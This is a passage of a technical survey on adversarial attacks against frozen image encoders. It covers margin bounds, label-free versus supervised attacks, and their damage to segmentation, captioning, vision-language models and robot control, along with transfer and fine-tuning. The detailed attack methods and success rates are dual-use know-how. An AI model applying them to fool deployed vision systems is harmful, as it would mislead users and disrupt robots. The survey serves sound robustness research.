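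Having a target matters more than choosing it well, since random targets from the batch gave about 85% of the full gain, bringing SimSiam to 42.9% under PGD. Choosing targets by the similarity score alone gave 44.6%, while using the entropy score alone gave 40.4%, which is worse than random. Selecting the targets added less than 5% to the training time.

The theoretical part of the objection is less convincing than the experiments. Kim, Ha and colleagues state that, for a simplified linear model, the positive-only loss leads to smaller perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm than the contrastive loss or a targeted attack. This cannot be right under the ℓ∞ limit of their own experiments, because the untargeted attack on a linear model already changes input values by the full ε, and no attack within the budget can exceed that. Their proof compares the values of the objectives, not the sizes of the perturbations.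 A difference in the direction of the perturbations explains the results better. Their plot of a few attacked images also suggests this, since the untargeted examples stay near clean images of their class and the targeted ones lie near class boundaries.

All these accuracies also describe encoders after training, so they show which attack is more useful for training an encoder, not which one would fool a finished system more often. Targeted attacks are not always more useful for training. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska fine-tuned MOCOv2, a contrastive method, untargeted U-PGD helped slightly more than targeted U-PGD, and a batch attack on the contrastive loss helped most.

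### What the attacker has to know

U-PGD needs only the encoder, a distance and one or two images. An attack on the training loss can require much more. MOCOv2, for example, takes its negatives from a queue of representations of earlier images, produced by a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's code for MOCOv2, the function for the loss-based attack takes both encoders, two views of each image, the queue and the temperature, while the function for untargeted U-PGD takes only the images and uses the main encoder.

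Most loss-based attacks come from training, when the developer has everything needed to compute the loss. Somebody who downloads a finished encoder may not have the queue, the second copy or the projection head. They can still collect other images as negatives, guess a temperature and apply the loss directly to the encoder's output, but the attack then maximises a different loss from the one the developer used.

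With a contrastive loss, the perturbation an image receives can also change with the choice of negatives, so repeating an experiment requires the same negatives as well as the same encoder and budget. Untargeted U-PGD doesn't depend on other images, and it can also be applied to encoders such as MAE, whose training loss doesn't compare views.

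## How label-free attacks relate mathematically to supervised attacks

Supervised and label-free attacks must both move the representation to affect the head's output, because it is the head's only input. A supervised attack moves the representation in the direction that increases one particular head's loss, while an untargeted label-free attack moves it as far as possible in any direction. If the head is linear, we can use simple algebra to work out how much we can infer about one attack from the other.

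### The direction each attack follows

A linear head gives class k the score wₖ · z + bₖ, where z is the representation. The margin of the predicted class y over another class j is the difference between their scores:

m = w · z + b, where w = w_y − w_j and b = b_y − b_j

The head scores y above j as long as the margin m is positive. If an attack moves the representation by p = f(x + δ) − f(x), the margin changes by w · p, and the constant b cancels.

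*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the best movement for an attacker who knows the head and could edit the representation directly. This movement points along w_j − w_y, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, because movement perpendicular to that direction has no effect on the margin.

A real attacker can edit only the input, so backpropagation has to turn the desired movement into pixel changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀ times the gradient with respect to the representation, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. FGSM and PGD therefore step along sign(Jᵀv), whether they attack a margin or the squared Euclidean distance, and only the vector v differs:

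| Attack | v |
|---|---|
| Supervised, lowering the margin of y over j | w_j − w_y |
| Untargeted label-free | f(x̂) − f(x) |
| Targeted label-free | f(x′) − f(x̂) |

If the supervised attack uses cross-entropy and there are several wrong classes, v is the sum of wₖ − w_y over the wrong classes k, with each term weighted by the probability the head gives class k.

### What a small movement guarantees

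The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much a movement can change the margin:

|w · p| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖p‖₂

Let R be the largest Euclidean movement of the representation that any perturbation within the budget can cause, and let m_j be the clean margin over class j. No perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class if

R < m_j / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ for every other class j

The result follows because, after any allowed perturbation, the margin over class j is at least m_j − ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · R, which is positive under this condition. The right-hand side of the condition is the distance from the clean representation to the decision boundary between y and j, so the condition means that no allowed perturbation can move the representation to a boundary. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this result for any encoder, regardless of how it was trained, in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness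 from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*.

R involves no label, but it limits every supervised attack because both kinds of attack choose from the same ball of inputs. Among all linear heads whose weight difference w has length 1, a head whose w points directly against the largest movement of the representation loses exactly R from its margin. An untargeted label-free attack is therefore a supervised attack on the linear head most favorable to the attacker.

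U-PGD may not find the largest movement, so the distance it reports can be smaller than R. For the same linear encoder f(x) = Wx, with W = [[3, 1], [0, 1]] and ε = 0.1, the largest movement is (0.4, 0.1), which has length 0.412 and occurs at δ = (0.1, 0.1). But an attack can stop at δ = (0.1, −0.1), where the movement has length 0.224. If a head has w = (1, 0) and a margin of 0.3, using 0.224 as R would make the decision seem safe, yet δ = (−0.1, −0.1) lowers the margin by 0.4 and changes the class. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the movement, which an attack does not provide.

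The condition is also stricter than necessary. Nern and colleagues checked it on encoders adversarially trained with labels, using an attack to estimate R. Every image that met the condition kept its class when they attacked the classifier, but many robust images did not meet it. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and a linear probe for CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 42.2% of images under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. With an encoder trained on ImageNet and a probe for a set of scene photographs, the figures were 85.3% and 56.2%.

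They proved a similar bound for the cross-entropy loss. An attack can raise the average loss by at most twice the length of the longest class weight vector times the average R. For the CIFAR-10 probe, this bound is 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, while the attack they ran raised the loss by only 0.74. Penalising large weights when training the probe reduced the longest vector to 2.1 and the rise in loss to 0.46. A smaller rise in loss doesn't by itself mean that fewer predictions changed, because halving all of a head's weights and constants halves the loss bound without changing any prediction or any distance to a boundary.

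### Why a large movement guarantees nothing

The converse would be that an attack that moves the representation far also changes the margin. The example encoder shows that this is false. The table lists the four corners of the allowed square and their effect on two different heads:

| δ | Movement p | Length of p | Margin change, w = (1, −4) | Margin change, w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.412 | 0 | +0.1 |
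| (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.4, −0.1) | 0.412 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.224 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.224 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

The label-free optimum does not change the margin of the head with w = (1, −4), because it moves the representation by (0.4, 0.1), which is perpendicular to w. A supervised attacker computes Wᵀw = (3, −3), steps against its signs to δ = (−0.1, 0.1), and lowers the margin by 0.6 while moving the representation about half as far.

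The Cauchy-Schwarz bound for this head is √17 × 0.412, or 1.7, nearly three times the largest change any attack can cause. A decision with a margin of 1 is therefore safe, although the bound is too loose to prove this. A decision with a margin of 0.5 is not safe, but an evaluator who tried only the label-free optimum would see no change in it.

The example also shows that the direction in representation space that lowers the margin fastest may not be the best one to aim for. That direction is −w = (−1, 4), but within the budget the encoder can move the representation along it only as far as (−0.025, 0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.425. The supervised step lowers the margin by 0.6, even though part of its movement is perpendicular to w and has no effect on the margin. Roth and colleagues proved their result for sets of allowed movements that are closed under orthogonal projection, and the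 movements this encoder can produce do not form such a set. They call the search for an input that produces a desired movement a pre-image problem. A step along Jᵀv solves this problem approximately, and it is certain to bring the representation closer to its goal only if the step is small enough and Jᵀv is not zero.

A realistic system has many more directions in which movement is wasted. A linear probe with ten classes has at most nine independent weight differences. The smallest DINOv2 encoder has 384 outputs, so at least 375 independent directions don't affect which class the probe predicts. A movement in a random direction would typically change a given margin by only about 5% of what the bound allows. But U-PGD's movements are not random, and an encoder may well be most sensitive in the directions that heads also rely on, so the 5% figure is not a prediction of the attack's performance.

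Many different representations produce the same scores, which can help an attacker. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes an attack that makes a linear head predict a chosen class without using any example of that class. This is possible because the representation doesn't have to resemble a natural one.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, saw a similar mismatch in classifiers. They looked for a single perturbation that moves a hidden layer's output as far as possible, averaged over a batch of images. In VGG-19, the perturbation for one layer had a stretching factor of 785 and changed 60% of predictions, while the perturbation for a later layer had a factor of 3,064 and changed 52%. The comparison is rough because layers have different scales, but the size of the movement clearly didn't determine how many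 predictions changed.

### The sign ambiguity and how a target removes it

With the second head, w = (0, 1), the untargeted attack can raise or lower the margin, depending on its random start. The perturbations (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) move the representation equally far, so U-PGD's objective has the same value for both. But the first raises the margin by 0.1, making the classifier more confident, while the second lowers it by 0.1.

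This holds for any encoder where it is close to linear. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that their optimum is also defined only up to sign. In a deep encoder, the two movements will differ somewhat at realistic budgets, but the longer one is not necessarily more harmful.

The sign ambiguity matters most when there are two classes, because at most one of the two signs can lower the margin. With many classes, a movement that raises the predicted class's score relative to one rival may lower it relative to another, so either sign can succeed. An attacker who can submit images to the finished system can also try both signs.

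A targeted attack has a preferred sign from the start. Let s be the shift from the source's representation to the target's. The attack minimises

‖p − s‖² = ‖p‖² − 2 p · s + ‖s‖²

Replacing p with −p changes the sign of the middle term but not the first or last. If reaching the target requires a shift of (−0.4, −0.1), δ = (−0.1, −0.1) produces it exactly, while −δ doubles the original distance to the target. Wang and colleagues found it hard to estimate a useful direction without a target image, so they built their untargeted attack from several targeted ones.

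An exact match guarantees the target's label. For an approximate match, the guarantee for small movements applies again, this time centred on the target. Let t be the class the head gives the target, and let ρ be the distance that remains after the attack. The attacked image is certain to receive class t if

ρ < (target's margin over class j) / ‖w_t − w_j‖₂ for every other class j

The result that shows a confident decision survives small perturbations therefore also shows that an attack succeeds despite a small mismatch with the target, provided the head classifies the target confidently. Suppose the head has two classes, with w = (1, −4), and the target again needs a shift of (−0.2, 0.5). The best perturbation, δ = (−0.1, 0.1), leaves a mismatch of ρ = 0.4. If the source's margin is 0.5, the head places the target in the other class with a margin of 1.7. Dividing this margin by the norm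 of w, √17, gives a limit of 0.412 on the mismatch. This is just above ρ, so the attack must succeed, and the source's margin falls to −0.1. If the source's margin is 1 instead, the target's margin is only 1.2 and the limit is 0.291. This is below ρ, so success is no longer guaranteed, and the attack fails with a margin of 0.4 remaining.

A target determines the sign, but moving toward it may not change the margin. For a required shift of (0.4, 0.3), the perturbation that gets closest to the target is (0.1, 0.1). It reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.2 but leaves the margin under w = (1, −4) unchanged. The attack closes the part of the gap that the encoder makes easy to close, but only closing the rest would change this head's margin.

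### A bound on the loss of any downstream head

Under Nguyen and colleagues' bound, an attack adds at most (M/√2) · √K to the clean loss. The bound also covers nonlinear heads, but it applies to the average loss, not to individual decisions. K is again the largest KL(Pₓ ‖ P_x̂) within the budget, averaged over images, where Pₓ is the distribution that the encoder outputs for image x. The head averages its predicted probabilities over vectors z drawn from Pₓ.

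The bound assumes that the distributions for all images cover the same set of representations, as Gaussians do, and that the head's loss lies between 0 and M for every representation and label. The images used to compute K must also come from the same distribution as those of the downstream task. The proof has four steps:

1. Let x̂ be the worst input for the head within the budget. The negative logarithm is convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss over the vectors z (Jensen's inequality).
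2. Replacing Pₓ with P_x̂ raises this average by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
3. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2).
4. Because x̂ is within the budget, its KL divergence is no larger than the label-free maximum. The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, which gives √K.

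The label disappears in step 4, for the same reason that R limits supervised attacks in the linear case.

The cap M on the loss is the most restrictive assumption, because ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest enforcing it by shrinking the head's class probabilities and adding the same small amount to each, so that none is below e⁻ᴹ. This doesn't change the predicted class, but it makes the head less confident. With ten classes and M = 3, even a perfect prediction gets a probability of about 0.55 and a loss of about 0.6.

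The probabilities must add up to 1, so M must be at least the natural logarithm of the number of classes. M = 3 works for at most 20 classes, while ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, requires M to be at least 6.9. Setting M = 10 would leave ImageNet predictions nearly intact, but keeping the second term below 0.3 would then require K to be below 0.0018, compared with 0.02 for M = 3.

Like the margin guarantee, this bound works in one direction only. A large K may come from changes the head ignores, and a K estimated with PGD may be too low. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves a related result, in which the adversarial loss on the unlabelled contrastive task bounds the average adversarial loss over downstream tasks, though the loss on an individual task can exceed that bound.

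### Nonlinear heads

For a nonlinear head, the margin's gradient with respect to the representation replaces w. This gradient changes as the representation moves, so a supervised attack must recompute it at every step. Nern and colleagues do not cover this case, but their argument still works if ‖w‖₂ is replaced by a Lipschitz constant L, the most the margin can change per unit of movement in the representation. The decision cannot change if, for every other class, R is smaller than the margin divided by L. L is hard to estimate because the gradient norm at the clean representation may underestimate it, and upper bounds that hold everywhere are often far too large for deep heads.

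Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, tested a local estimate of L as a way to predict how far the representation must move before a model breaks down. The models they tested process graphs, such as citation networks. Over 11 combinations of model and dataset, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured values, which fell to 0.53 when they left out the OpenGraph model. They treat the estimate as a heuristic.

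Nonlinear heads aren't necessarily more fragile than linear ones. OpenGraph's own transformer head broke down when Kumar and Mishra moved the representation by 15% of its length. A small neural network trained on the same representations broke down at 9%, and a linear probe at 4%.

Some nonlinear heads allow an explicit bound. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that give matching images and captions similar vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's representation with the text vector of each class name, using cosine similarity. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proved a limit on how much this similarity can differ between two versions of the encoder. The same inequality holds for a clean and an attacked representation:

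change in similarity ≤ 2 · ‖p‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂

A margin is the difference between two similarities, so it can change by at most twice as much as either similarity can. If the similarities for the top two classes differ by 0.04, moving the representation by less than 1% of its length cannot change the decision.

This classifier ignores the length of the representation, so a supervised attack on it gains nothing from changing that length. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that large vision-language models built on CLIP use the representation without normalising it. A movement that is harmless to the classifier could therefore affect these models. The Euclidean movement includes changes in both length and direction, so it is relevant to the classifier and to the vision-language models.

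No finite L exists for heads that work in discrete steps. For example, one of the graph models replaces each representation with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny movement across the border between two entries can change the output abruptly, while a larger movement that crosses no border has no effect.

### What the attacker gains from knowing the head

An attacker who knows the head can determine the direction and sign that the label-free objective doesn't specify, and can also tell when to stop. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that the smallest Euclidean change that fools a linear classifier goes straight to the nearest decision boundary. An attacker without the head doesn't know where the boundaries are and will usually use the whole perturbation budget.

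Kumar and Mishra express the budget needed to change a decision as the margin divided by the gain, which is how far the attack moves the representation towards the boundary per unit of budget. In the example with w = (1, −4), the supervised attack has a gain of 6, so a margin of 0.3 requires a budget of ε = 0.05. The label-free optimum has a gain of zero, so no budget would change the decision.

Labelled examples can replace much of the attacker's knowledge of the head. *Headless Horseman* includes an attack that ignores the head and uses the average representation of each class, computed from labelled images. If a head scored each class by the squared distance between the input's representation and that class's average, the margin between two classes would be linear in the representation, with a weight difference w proportional to the difference between the two averages. The averages therefore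 give the attacker an approximation of the real head's w.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker computed perturbations on one ResNet-18 and applied them to a second, separately trained ResNet-18. At ε = 8/255, the attack with class averages reduced the second network's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for PGD using the first network's head. At ε = 4/255, the attacks reduced it to 37.6% and 35.2%, respectively. Using the exact head added little once the attacker knew roughly where the classes were, but computing the class averages required labels for the victim's task, which a label-free attacker doesn't have.

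## Effects on systems built on the attacked encoder

A label-free attack may move a representation far in a direction that a particular head ignores, so only experiments can show how much it damages real systems. Pulfer and colleagues attacked 18 image encoders using PGD with mean-centred cosine similarity. They tested the attacked images on classification and segmentation, and for some encoders also on image search, captioning and question answering. The attack used none of the heads for these tasks.

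### Two heads on one encoder

To compare attacks fairly, Pulfer and colleagues gave all the attacked images the same overall distortion as well as limiting each pixel change to eight levels. They measured distortion with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS)

The PSNR of the attacked images was set to 40 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square (RMS) change in pixel values of about 2.6 levels out of 255. A higher PSNR means less distortion. The images were also rounded to whole levels, saved as ordinary image files and loaded again, so the attacks had to still work after storage.

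Two heads were trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, using the smallest DINOv2 encoder, ViT-S, which was kept frozen. One head classifies the image, and the other performs segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The results are averaged over the classes and given as a percentage, so a perfect score is 100.

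Ordinary image edits did little harm to either head. Strong JPEG compression left classification accuracy at 95.8% and segmentation at 81.2, almost the same as on clean images. Shrinking the images to 98 × 98 pixels lowered the scores to 88.5% and 61.3. The attacks did far more damage:

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Label-free, on the class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
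| Label-free, on the patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Label-free, on both | 2.0% | 13.3 |
| Supervised, on classification | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Supervised, on segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Each supervised attack did the most damage to its own task, but the label-free attack on the patch tokens did nearly as much damage to both tasks. An attacker can therefore be almost as effective without knowing the task.

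The segmentation attack carried over poorly to classification, leaving accuracy at 40.6%, but the classification attack harmed segmentation about as much as the label-free attack on the class token did. Pulfer and colleagues' conclusion that supervised attacks carry over poorly to other tasks therefore holds only for the segmentation attack. In their example images, the segmentation head often still traced the object's outline correctly after a classification attack but gave it the wrong class, which mIoU counts as an error.

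### When a label-free attack beats a supervised one

Pulfer and colleagues summarise such comparisons with the relative efficiency of a label-free attack:

relative efficiency = 100% × (clean score − score under label-free attack) / (clean score − score under supervised attack)

Relative efficiency is the drop in score caused by the label-free attack, as a percentage of the drop caused by the supervised attack on the same task. For segmentation with ViT-S, the patch-token attack lowered the score by 69.8 points and the supervised attack lowered it by 72.2, a relative efficiency of 97%. Across both tasks and two sizes of DINOv2, the lowest relative efficiency was 80%, for the class-token attack on segmentation with the larger ViT-B encoder.

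The highest value was 102%, for the patch-token attack on segmentation with ViT-B. It left an mIoU of 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the supervised attack. The best possible supervised attack is at least as strong as the label-free one, because both had the same distortion budget and a supervised attacker who found the label-free perturbation could use it. The supervised attack in the experiment must therefore have missed a more damaging perturbation. Its PGD steps may have stopped short of the optimum, or the loss they increased may not have matched mIoU closely enough.

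Relative efficiency also depends on how well the supervised attack works. In a separate test on ViT-S, Pulfer and colleagues reported an mIoU of 11.8 under a supervised segmentation attack, instead of 9.2. Using 11.8 would raise the patch-token attack's relative efficiency from 97% to just over 100%.

The results also vary by encoder. On classification with DINOv2, the label-free attack sometimes did better than the supervised one. It did much worse on MAE and I-JEPA, which both learn by predicting hidden parts of images.

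### Image search, captions and questions

Pulfer and colleagues tested image search on photographs of Oxford buildings, measuring mean average precision, which is high when the correct matches rank near the top. For the smallest DINOv2 encoder, the attack reduced the score from 82.1 to 0.6 on easy queries and from 41.4 to 0.5 on hard ones. The largest encoder, ViT-G, scored slightly higher under attack, at 7.4 on easy queries and 4.2 on hard ones.

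Size may not be the reason for this difference. Çağatan and colleagues, who compared self-supervised encoders on several tasks, point out that only the largest DINOv2 model learned entirely by self-supervision, while Meta trained the smaller ones to imitate it. They also warn about comparisons with MAE, which its developers partly fine-tune because it does poorly with a linear probe. An encoder's robustness score can therefore reflect its training data and its head as well as its training method.

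CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text, so it needs no trained classification head. On a test set with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Pulfer and colleagues' attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 56% to 0.03%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing. The attack pushes the image's vector away from its original direction rather than just scrambling it. The text vector for the correct class usually lies close to that original direction, which may explain why accuracy fell below chance.

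Damage to the encoder also reaches language models that use its output. Pulfer and colleagues attacked SigLIP, the image encoder in PaliGemma, without running the much larger language model Gemma. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people:

| PSNR | RMS change in levels | Caption score (CIDEr) | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
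|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 131.4 | 95.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 45 dB | 1.4 | 33.0 | 83.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| 40 dB | 2.6 | 16.4 | 76.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 35 dB | 4.5 | 3.6 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 28.5% |

In one example, a caption about three dogs near a fire hydrant changed to one about a cat eating a mouse. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell least, probably because a guess is right about half the time.

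Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four newer vision-language models in the same way. The image encoder accounts for 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in these models, so attacking it alone saves a lot of computation. For Qwen2.5-VL, attacking the encoder produced an attacked image in about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

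Zini and colleagues asked each model for a one-sentence description of 1,000 attacked images. Another language model then judged whether an untargeted attack had changed the meaning, or whether a targeted attack had produced a description that fitted the target image:

| Model | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
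| Granite-Vision | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Changing an image's description was much easier than making it match a chosen target image. The source and target images were paired at random, so a targeted attack might have to make the system describe a photo of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. The success rates for untargeted attacks may be somewhat too high, since the judge could count a difference in emphasis as a change of meaning.

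These models may still be vulnerable to targeted attacks despite the low targeted rates. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the rate fell slightly when the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.20, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The attack may therefore be limited by its 50-step search, or by a distance measure that doesn't reflect what the language model uses from the representation.

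### Attacking attention

In a vision transformer, each token collects information from the others, and the attention matrix sets how much weight each one gets. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked this matrix in the encoder's last layer. Their attack makes tokens attend to parts of the image that they would normally ignore. It needs no labels, and they compared it with an attack on the representation and with a combination of both. (Their printed formula for the combined attack has a sign error. It minimises the distance from the clean representation, which would undo the attack.)

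Attacking the representation worked better for classification. With a budget of two levels, it fooled a ViT-B/16 classifier on 97.9% of images, compared with 86.4% for the attention attack and 99.9% for supervised PGD. The order reversed for tasks that depend on where things are. On DINOv2 ViT-S, with a budget of eight levels, the results were:

| Task | Clean | Supervised attack | Attack on the representation | Attack on attention |
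|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU, higher is better) | 42.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.49 | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

The supervised attack has a clear advantage on depth estimation, which predicts how far away each pixel is. By Pulfer and colleagues' measure, the relative efficiency of the attention attack is about 48% on this task, and only 39% on the larger ViT-B. Knowing the head may matter more for depth estimation because the score depends on the size of the error. A depth estimate can always get worse, whereas pushing a classifier further after it has chosen the wrong class doesn't change its score.

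Silva and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of BLIP-2, a captioning model. On their scale, the CIDEr score fell from 1.29 to 0.19 when they attacked the representation and to 0.08 when they attacked attention. They suggest that captioning, like segmentation, depends on relations between parts of the image. Combining the two attacks was the most effective approach, or close to it, on most tasks, so it is a reasonable choice for an attacker who doesn't know what task the encoder will be used for.

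### Video detectors and robots

In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked VideoMAE, a public video encoder. They tested three detectors that find actions in long videos using features from the frozen encoder. All three had a mean average precision of about 50 on clean videos. An attack that only increased the distance between clean and attacked representations reduced this to about 7, with a budget of eight levels and four steps.

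The full method reduced it to below 0.5 by adding a contrastive loss that makes each attacked frame harder to match with its clean original, and another term that makes the representations of neighbouring frames less alike. Most of the improvement came from the contrastive loss.

Robots can also depend on an image encoder. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attacked three of them in simulation with a visible patch that covered about 5% of the image. They optimised the patch to change the image representation and its similarity to the representation of the instruction. This requires the model's encoders but not the rest of the model. The table shows how often the robot failed, averaged over four groups of tasks:

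| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π₀ | 15% | 19% | 46% |

Two attacks that were designed for OpenVLA and use the whole model made it fail about 97% of the time, so knowing only the encoders was enough here. OpenVLA has one camera, while the other two models also have a camera on the robot's wrist, which may explain part of their resistance. A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so these results provide little evidence about perturbations too small to notice.

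### Transfer to other encoders

In the experiments above, the attacker had the same encoder as the victim. Attacks worked far less well on other encoders. When Pulfer and colleagues tested perturbations from each of their 18 encoders on all the others at 40 dB, most did little damage. Perturbations transferred more often between different sizes of the same kind of encoder, but still unreliably. Supervised attacks also transferred unreliably.

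Silva and colleagues found a similar drop in a test that matched photographs with captions. For 99% of the photographs, their combined attack stopped CLIP from ranking a correct caption first. On three other models, including a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, it succeeded for only 2.4% to 6.4% of the photographs.

However, a more determined attacker can do better. Pulfer and colleagues raised the distortion to 32 dB, an RMS change of about 6.4 levels, and computed label-free attacks on an encoder called iBOT. They then measured classification accuracy with three other encoders:

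| Attack computed on iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| PGD with momentum | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| Gradients from randomly altered copies | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

Momentum carries part of each step over to the next. Altering the image before computing each gradient makes the perturbation less dependent on the details of one network. With this method, the label-free attack transferred slightly better than the supervised one. The weak transfer at 40 dB is therefore due to the small distortion and the simple attack as well as the differences between encoders.

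Lu and colleagues also found some transfer to commercial models. They computed attacks on SigLIP with a budget of 16 levels, twice that of their other tests, and tested them on action recognition in videos. The attacks changed 48.8% of the correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% of those from GPT-5 mini. Random noise of the same size might also have changed some of these answers.

### Fine-tuned copies of the encoder

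Many developers fine-tune a public encoder before using it, so the attacker has the original but not the victim's version. Pulfer and colleagues tested two kinds of fine-tuning on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters and trains small matrices that are added to some of them. The attacks used only the original encoder and, in the supervised case, its original head:

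| Encoder | Attack | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Label-free | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2 | Supervised | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Label-free | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | Supervised | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Label-free | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | Supervised | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning blocked most of the damage. The accuracies after full fine-tuning don't show exactly how much damage remained, because fine-tuning can also improve performance on clean images. MAE scored 71.5% on clean images before full fine-tuning and 87.3% under attack afterward.

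This protection depends on the attacker not having the fine-tuned parameters. Someone who obtained them could attack the new encoder directly, and these results give no evidence that it would resist.

The video experiments agree with the LoRA results. AdaTAD, an action detector, adapts VideoMAE by training a few parameters. Its mean average precision is 53.2 on clean videos. Lu and colleagues reduced it to 19.2 with a distance-only attack computed on the original VideoMAE, and to 3.1 with the strongest version of their method. The detectors with a frozen encoder lost more under the distance-only attack, so the adaptation provided some protection. Lu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes the gradient in each block of the network and backpropagation multiplies these changes, so the attacker's steps point in a somewhat different direction from the best steps against the fine-tuned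 model.

### AdvEncoder and universal perturbations

All the small perturbations described so far were computed for a particular image or video. AdvEncoder, which Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, produces one universal perturbation that an attacker can add to any image. It trains a generator on unlabelled images, but the generator always receives the same random input, so it returns the same perturbation each time. The generator in the *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* adapts its output to each image.

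AdvEncoder's training loss has three parts. A contrastive term pushes each attacked image's representation away from that of its clean version, and another term keeps the perturbation small. The third increases the difference between the high-frequency components (edges and fine texture) of the clean and attacked images. If the filter that extracts these components is linear, this difference depends only on the perturbation, apart from the effects of clipping, so the term rewards fine texture in the perturbation.

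Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 encoders trained with 14 different methods, using a budget of ten levels. They trained the generator on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested classifiers on four datasets, including one of traffic signs. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 83%, depending on the training method. A visible patch covering 3% of the image succeeded 91% to 95% of the time. The perturbation also harmed image search, reducing mean average precision on one dataset from 63–81 to 22–25.

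Khrulkov and Oseledets computed universal perturbations without labels in 2017, before AdvEncoder. Çağatan and colleagues describe L4A, a method that targets an encoder's early layers, which change less during fine-tuning. In one comparison on six encoders, AdvEncoder succeeded in 53% to 62% of cases, and three versions of L4A succeeded in 25% to 54%.

Zhou and colleagues report that AdvEncoder transfers between training methods and still works after full fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Pulfer and colleagues. However, Zhou and colleagues tested only encoders with the same small architecture, and their perturbation had to work on many images, which may make it less dependent on one network's details. They also fine-tuned on little data, while Pulfer and colleagues used ImageNet, so the fine-tuned encoders in Zhou and colleagues' tests may have stayed closer to the originals, as in the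 *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*.

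## Measuring attack success without labels

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the predicted class changes. An encoder without a classification head predicts no class, so a tester can measure only how far the representation moved. That distance depends on the encoder's scale and can't be compared directly between encoders. Even within one encoder, some regions hold more representations than others, so a movement that passes many other images' representations in a dense region may pass none in a sparse one.

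Petrov and Kwiatkowska compare the effect of an attack with the distances between clean images. Their six measures need only the encoder and a collection of unlabelled images.

### Six measures on four points

Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, and the collection has four images, A to D, with representations 0, 1, 4 and 10. The distances between the six pairs are 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10. An untargeted attack on each image gives these results:

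| Image | Clean | Attacked | Distance moved | Universal quantile | Other images now closer than its own clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −5 | 5 | 50% | none |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 17% | C |
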